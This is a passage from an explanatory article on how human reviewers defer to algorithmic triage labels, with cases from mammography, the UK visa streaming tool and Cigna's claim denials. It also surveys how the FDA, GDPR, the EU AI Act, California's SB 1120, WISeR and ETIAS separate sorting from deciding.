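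*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes a test in which radiologists read 758 old screening mammograms without knowing that half the women had cancer. Six weeks later, they read the same mammograms again with Lunit's scores and marks.

| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
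| Half-cancer queue, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Half-cancer queue, with AI | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually noticed how many cancers there were and became quicker to suspect one. But the original readers were different people, and they could see earlier images and medical histories, which probably helped them clear healthy women.

Seeing the AI's result then moved the readers back toward its cut-off, which an earlier study had matched to the average radiologist's specificity in ordinary screening. Individual readers dropped a suspicion 168 times and added one 6 times. They were right to drop it in 111 cases, but the other 57 involved women with cancer. A threshold that suits the whole population can therefore be wrong for the reviewer's queue, even when the software ranks the cases well.

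Real triage changes the mix much less than this experiment did. If nobody had read the examinations tagged normal in PRAIM, the share of women in the remaining queue who had a detectable cancer would have risen from about 0.6% to 1.4%. Designs that order the queue have the opposite problem, because cancer is so rare among the examinations tagged normal that few people could stay alert for it. PRAIM's radiologists found one cancer in roughly 5,800 of those examinations, and they spent a median of 16 seconds on each.

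### Reviewers who get tired

The escalation rule treats a reviewer's error rate as fixed, but people's accuracy changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop with 197 radiologists whose specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's method replaces the fixed error rate with one that depends on time, so the escalation threshold also changes during the day.

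In the running example, the threshold is 91% when reviewers err 4% of the time. If their error rate rises to 6% in the afternoon, the threshold falls to 89%, and the model starts closing the whole 90% group.

Mou and colleagues trained a neural network to learn how a reviewer's accuracy usually changes and to update its estimate from recent results. They tested it on a simple photo-sorting task, with simulated reviewers who followed the accuracy curves of three real people. The combined accuracy of model and reviewer rose from 90.4% to 93.7% for a person whose accuracy dropped sharply partway through, and from 93.9% to 94.8% for a steadier person. Replaying the people's actual answers gave similar gains, although the smallest could be due to chance. The method also helped with chest X-rays and hate speech, again with simulated reviewers, but for the X-rays the researchers exaggerated the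 weekly pattern of fatigue to make differences between methods visible.

Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern, since withholding all feedback on the photo-sorting reviewers' recent results reduced that benefit by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when a reviewer had an unusually bad spell. But the system gets information about reviewers only from the cases it sends them, so if it stops escalating, it can't detect that they have recovered.

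The method conflicts with a triage-only design because it lets the model decide more when a reviewer is tired. An institution that wants to keep people in charge could instead use the same estimates to schedule breaks or send a case to a fresher colleague. The institution would also have a minute-by-minute record of each employee's accuracy, which Mou and colleagues warn could be used to monitor workers.

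### The British visa tool

From 2015, the UK Home Office used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications green, amber or red for risk. Officers made every decision, so formally this was an ordering design. The best record of how it worked is *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017), by the independent inspectorate for borders and immigration (ICIBI). The table shows the report's figures for visit visas at the Croydon office.

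| Rating | Applications, January and February 2017 | Granted | Decisions expected per officer per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96.4% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81.1% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 48.6% | 25 |

The targets allowed about 6 minutes for a green application and 17 for a red one. Managers had to check every decision that went against the rating, whether a refused green or a granted red. At most five managers had more than 3,600 of these to check in two months. They did not have to check the 13,000 or so greens that officers granted, except as part of general quality control. An officer who agreed with the label therefore finished sooner and was less likely to be checked. The inspectors warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

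The grant rates can't show how much the ratings influenced officers, because riskier applications would have been refused more often even without ratings. At the Croydon office, someone once temporarily deleted a question from the tool by mistake, and some applications that would have been green came out amber. Comparing their refusal rate with that of similar green applications would have isolated the effect of the color, but the inspectors recorded only that the mistake created extra work.

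In a later report, *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020), inspectors were confident that officers didn't automatically refuse red applications. They were less sure that officers judged green ones individually, since Croydon staff put the grant rate for those at 99.5%. The Home Office had strongly rejected the suggestion that the tool was making decisions.

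In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with help from the campaign group Foxglove. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) reports that the Home Office had admitted using nationality as a factor, and that people of listed nationalities automatically got a red rating. A nationality could join the list if many of its applicants had "adverse events", which included refused visas. The claimants alleged that red ratings led to refusals, which then justified more red ratings. They also alleged that the tool discriminated unlawfully and that its ratings biased officers.

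No court ruled on these allegations. The Home Office denied discrimination but suspended the tool from 7 August 2020. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020) reports that the department promised to assess any new system's effects on equality and data protection. Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020) quotes the department as saying it had already been reviewing the tool. An "interim workflow routing solution" replaced the tool, according to EIN, an immigration law service. In *An inspection of visit visa operations* (2023), the inspectorate ICIBI found that the replacement appeared to comply with equality law.

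Some accounts overstate the official findings. The claimants cited the 2017 inspection as saying the tool had become a "de facto decision-making tool", but the inspectors wrote only that there was a risk of this. UK Human Rights Blog gives a 99.5% grant rate for green alongside 48.59% for red, but the figures are about two years apart.

### Cigna's claim reviews

At the American health insurer Cigna, the dispute was over whether reviewers looked at the cases at all. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) described a system called PxDx in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. The system checked whether a test matched the patient's diagnosis on a list of accepted combinations and passed mismatches to company doctors, who signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors signed more than 300,000 denials in two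 months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 30,000 hours at the six minutes the Home Office allowed for a green visa application.

The figures come from company records that ProPublica obtained. Signing a batch takes about as long whether it holds one claim or fifty, so the average doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each file for a second. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said that PxDx was simple code-matching software for routine, low-cost tests. It also said that the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment, but patients could still end up with the bill.

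Patients sued Cigna in 2023, alleging that it had illegally let software replace the medical review their plans promised. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to continue. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the alleged conduct would be unlawful if it occurred.

PxDx also shows that the problem doesn't require advanced AI. A list of codes was enough to cause it, because the workflow made agreeing with the label almost effortless.

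### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and, drawing on evidence like this, argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. In his view, the requirement then does harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and letting the agency blame front-line staff when something goes wrong. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show by experiment that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public review.

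The visa tool fits this argument well. The government's authorization allowed officials to examine an application more closely because of the applicant's nationality, but not to decide it on that basis. The rating was permissible only because an officer was involved, so the Home Office had a strong interest in describing the officer's judgment as independent.

Even biased reviewers catch errors that nobody else would. Taib and colleagues' readers found 39% of the cancers the software missed. If the software had closed those cases, they would have found none. Removing reviewers because they are imperfect would make things worse unless the institution also removed the software.

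But the same readers found 71% of those cancers without the software. Whether 39% counts as a success depends on what the institution would otherwise have done. If it would have fully automated the decision, the reviewer is a real safeguard. If it would have kept human review and adopted the software only because a person would "remain in the loop", Green's objection holds for these cases, and the software has to make up for the loss in other cases. AI-supported screening did this in the MASAI trial, finding more cancers overall than standard double reading. The Home Office published no comparable test of its tool.

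### Remedies and how well they work

Hiding the label until the reviewer has made a first judgment is the most direct remedy. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings took no longer on the task. They agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so they also missed some good advice. Hiding the label is most useful where the label is often wrong, as in the ambiguous bin.

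Reviewers who make a first judgment without the AI can still defer to it afterward. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents reassessed mammograms with AI output. When they changed a grade, they sometimes said the AI output had shown them something they had overlooked, and about as often said they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI.

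Dratsch suggested other remedies in RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, including showing the probability behind each label. Nalisnick and colleagues cite two user studies that cast doubt on this remedy. In one, people benefited from seeing confidence scores whether or not the scores were well calibrated. In the other, people did better when the scores were deliberately skewed.

Even with the label hidden, reviewers who receive only ambiguous cases know that the software had doubts. Mixing in clear cases removes that clue and makes the queue more like the full population. Kunar and colleagues describe a related test by Wolfe and colleagues, in which a run of mostly negative images included some stretches with many targets. People got accurate feedback on those stretches and missed fewer of the rare targets. Adding clear negatives to a queue of hard cases follows the same logic as adding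 positives to a queue that has too few, but it needs its own test.

The cost would be modest. In the running example, adding 300 clear cases to the 3,000 escalated ones would take 1,500 worth of reviewing. If the institution picked the clear cases at random, reviewing them would also audit the clear bin.

Attempts to motivate reviewers have had mixed results. Kunar and colleagues falsely told volunteers with no medical training that they were missing about 40% of cancers in a set of mammograms. The volunteers then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and they became no better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. Signing a pledge to do their best made no difference with mammograms, but a reminder of the task's medical importance reduced misses. Having two people search the same images also worked in earlier experiments, but it took twice the labor.

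The evidence for limiting caseloads is fairly weak. In laboratory experiments, forcing people to slow down did little to reduce how often they missed targets. At Croydon, the daily target for green visit visas fell from 75 in 2017 to 54 in 2019, yet the reported grant rate rose from 96.4% to 99.5%. The tool and the mix of applicants also changed, so these figures are weak evidence about the effect of time alone. The other remedies still require a limit, because nobody can form a first judgment in 1.2 seconds.

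In 2017 the inspectors proposed an easier change, extending quality checks to green applications that officers had granted. A random 3% of those at Croydon would have been about 390 files over two months, compared with the 3,600 decisions against the rating that managers already had to check.

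## How law separates sorting from deciding

When reviewers approve nearly every label, the label is close to a verdict, and a court may treat it as one. Laws draw the line between sorting and deciding in different places. American device rules limit what sorting software may show and do. Under European data protection law, the line depends on how heavily someone relies on a score, while under the EU's AI Act it depends mainly on the kind of task. Some statutes restrict only refusals.

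### Triage software in American radiology

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a product category for software that only sorts medical images. The regulation, 21 CFR 892.2080, covers programs that analyze scans and notify chosen clinicians when a scan looks urgent. A program in this category doesn't point to a location in the image or remove a case from the reading queue, and the usual standard of care remains the default for every case. According to the FDA's *Product Classification* entry, the program gives no information from its analysis beyond the triage and notification.

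This is a legal definition of an ordering design. It covers an alert like the one in the Houston stroke trial. It doesn't cover software that closes normal chest X-rays without a doctor, because the closed cases leave the queue. It also wouldn't cover the alert in the German screening study, which marked the suspect region.

A separate rule, *21 CFR 892.2060* (*Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*), covers programs that rate how suspicious a lesion looks. A clinician makes the decision under both rules, but the manufacturers need different evidence. The maker of a diagnostic program has to show that image readers perform better with it, while the maker of a triage program has to show effective triage, such as the regulation's example of a shorter time to review for the prioritized images.

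That example leaves out the patients whom the software ranks too low. In the earlier two-queue calculation, the software sped up the flagged scans but made these patients wait longer. A product with those results could look excellent in a test that covered only prioritized images. The regulation does require the label to report the algorithm's diagnostic accuracy, including for relevant subgroups, so a hospital can at least estimate how many patients the software will miss.

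Manufacturers are still releasing AI triage software. In November, the FDA cleared a product that looks for bowel perforation and eight other problems (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*).

### When a credit score is a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions about people. It applies under three conditions (Verfassungsblog, 2023): there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes them or if the person explicitly consents.

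A German lender refused a loan to a person identified in court papers as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and argued that it merely supplied information, while the lender made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). Under the ruling, which Michalsons reproduces, producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*.

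The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If the lender alone had counted as the decision-maker, OQ could have demanded an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know how the score worked. SCHUFA knew but would have owed OQ no explanation. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the ruling also treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

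The ruling doesn't specify how much reliance is too much. In the earlier lending example, underwriters approved most of the referred applicants, so the referral label had little effect on the outcome. If 95% of referred applicants were refused, the label would look much more like SCHUFA's score. Fannie Mae's referrals come close to this when borrowers' credit scores are below its minimum for manual underwriting.

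But a high refusal rate is imperfect evidence, as it was for the British visa ratings, because underwriters might have refused the same people without the score. A lender could check by hiding the score from the underwriter in a random sample of cases and comparing refusal rates. The Court didn't require such a test. It sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed this kind of scoring.

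A separate EU proposal to amend the GDPR and other laws may change Article 22. The proposal was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Under the European Commission's 2025 draft, a lender could rely on the exception for contracts even where a person could have made the decision.

### The AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks

The EU's AI Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including credit scoring, assessing visa applications and triaging emergency patients. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and design for human oversight, among other duties.

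Article 6(3), as adopted in 2024, exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must also do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment
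- perform a task that prepares for an assessment

The Act's preamble gives examples such as sorting incoming documents into categories, spotting duplicate applications and translating files.

The exemption for preparatory tasks never applies to a system that profiles people, even if it only assigns triage labels. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as their economic situation, health or reliability. A program that sorts loan files by the applicant's chance of repaying is therefore subject to the high-risk rules even if an underwriter decides every case, while one that sorts them by whether a payslip is missing could be exempt.

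The same distinction separates two visa tools described earlier. Canada's software assigns study-permit files to officers based on properties of the file, so it might qualify for an exemption like this one if it can assign them without evaluating the applicant. The British streaming tool rated applicants for risk, partly by nationality, and would almost certainly count as profiling. Neither country is in the EU, so the comparison only illustrates the test.

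The 2026 amendments, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly gave companies more time. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that they appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24 and entered into force three days later. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into products.

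Addleshaw Goddard's list of key changes includes the deadlines and the registration of high-risk systems, but not the conditions of the exemption or the exclusion of profiling. The Commission has also issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. As of December 2026, a lender that sorts applicants by score has a year before these duties take effect.

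### Rules that restrict only refusals

One-way rules, such as Washington State's law on prior authorization, require a person for refusals, which avoids the question of how much a label influences the reviewer. The California Legislature's *SB 1120* (2025) has applied to health plans and disability insurers since January 1, 2025. Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* notes that SB 1120 appears to cover reviews before, during and after treatment.

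California's law restricts more than automated denials. Proskauer's *This New Year California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI* quotes it as saying that AI may not "deny, delay or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed professional may determine whether care is necessary. The word "delay" matters for triage because the only effect of an ambiguous label is often to make someone wait.

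Medicare, the federal insurance programme mostly for people aged 65 and over, is testing a similar restriction with a different financial incentive. Its WISeR model (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pays private contractors to check requests for selected treatments. The model started in six states on January 1, 2026 and will run until the end of 2031, according to *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. HIT Consultant (2025) reports that a clinician must review any request the contractor doesn't approve, and that patients can still appeal.

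Jones Day's *Coming January 2026 CMS Launches AI Program to Screen Prior Authorization Requests* (2025) notes that contractors receive a share of the spending they avert. Suppose that share were 10% and a treatment cost $10,000. A denial that survived appeal would earn the contractor $1,000, and an approval would earn nothing. If a clinician's review cost $100, the contractor would profit on average from sending a request to the clinician whenever the chance of a lasting denial was above 10%. That threshold would depend on the contractor's fee but not on the harm a wrong denial does to the patient.

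CMS expects contractors to focus on getting each decision right the first time. It will monitor denials and can cut a contractor's payments or remove it from the model, according to DLA Piper (2026). But Reed Smith's *CMS launches WISeR Model to target waste* reports that CMS officials gave no details in July 2025 on how extensive the clinical review had to be. A requirement for human review has little effect if doctors can sign denials in batches, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did.

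On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the notice creating WISeR is a rule that Congress can overturn. According to HCC Buddy's *Medicare's WISeR AI prior-auth model still binds your claims* (2026), a Senate resolution to overturn it was pending in July, and providers still had to comply.

EU border law has the same asymmetry. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will screen visitors who don't need a visa. Under Article 21 of its founding regulation, the system automatically issues an authorization if its checks produce no hit. A hit is first checked to confirm that the data really match. If they do, a national unit manually decides whether to approve or refuse the application, as Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* describes.

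Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018), ETIAS applicants normally get a decision within 96 hours. Officials can take up to two weeks longer if they ask for more information, or up to 30 days longer if they call the applicant to an interview.

ETIAS is not yet in operation. The EU had planned to open the system in late 2026, but in October *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (Corry, 2026) reported that it had no confirmed launch date.

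### An applicant who waits six weeks

Suppose software is 60% confident about an applicant and labels the case ambiguous. A reviewer reaches the file after six weeks and refuses it. Applicants with a clearly positive label got same-day approval. The table applies each rule to these facts, changing only what the person applied for or, in radiology, what the patient was waiting for. It treats ETIAS as if it were running.

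| Rule | What the person wants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FDA triage category | A scan result | The software stays within its category, because the scan never left the queue |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A loan | The label is a decision if the reviewer drew strongly on it; the effect of the wait alone is unsettled |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | A loan | No exemption, because the software profiles applicants; duties start in December 2027 |
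| California's SB 1120 | A treatment | A possible violation, if the software's view of medical necessity caused the delay |
| WISeR's human-review rule | A treatment | No violation, if a clinician made the refusal |
| ETIAS | A travel authorization | A person properly made the refusal, but too late |

Both treatment rows involve the same facts and a refusal by a human, but the answers differ because California's statute covers delay as well as denial. An insurer could argue that a shortage of reviewers caused the wait. The best test of that defense is how long the request would have taken without the software. If everyone used to wait two weeks, the label made this patient worse off, but if everyone used to wait eight, the software may have helped by taking easy requests out of the queue.

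A deadline makes that argument unnecessary. The law that SB 1120 amended already gave California health plans five business days to decide ordinary requests once they had the necessary information. An insurer that took six weeks would have missed that deadline regardless of what the software did.

The loan is harder to judge because Article 22 could apply at two points. It could apply to the refusal, depending on how far the reviewer relied on the label. It could also apply earlier, when the software sent the file to a slow queue, because no person took part in that step and it could have a significant effect if the applicant lost a house while waiting. The court's concern in SCHUFA about gaps in protection helps the applicant, but that case was about scores that led to refusals. A lender would answer that every queue involves waiting and that a person made the final decision.

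That uncertainty would benefit the lender described earlier, which makes its model give low-confidence predictions for people the lender doesn't want to serve. If those people give up while waiting, they may have no final decision to challenge. Discrimination law could be a better route if they share a protected trait such as ethnicity.

### Enforcement so far

The FDA's record mostly concerns products that haven't reached the market. In October 2025 the agency received a petition to exempt some triage and diagnostic software from premarket review, as Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports. It refused on April 1, 2026, for reasons Carey describes in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Over several years, the FDA had put on hold every application it eventually cleared for one type of computer-aided detection or diagnosis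 software, each time partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of those manufacturers already had an authorized product.

In its petition, the company Harrison.ai also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less safe or effective. The FDA disagreed, because a radiologist often doesn't know the true diagnosis when the software gives its output. In breast screening, finding out may require a biopsy. The refusal shows that the FDA checks products before sale, but it isn't evidence of how hospitals use them afterward.

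In 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for refusing to explain why its software had rejected a customer's credit card application. The same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court held that Uber hadn't shown that their involvement was more than symbolic, and treated the deactivations as automated decisions.

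The insurance rules also carry penalties. A willful violation of the California act that governs health plans is a crime, and CMS can take money from a WISeR contractor. These penalties will be hard to impose without records of what the reviewers did, because a refusal signed by a doctor looks the same whether the doctor spent ten minutes on the file or one second. A regulator would need to know how long each reviewer spent reading, which documents they opened and how they did on test cases with known answers.
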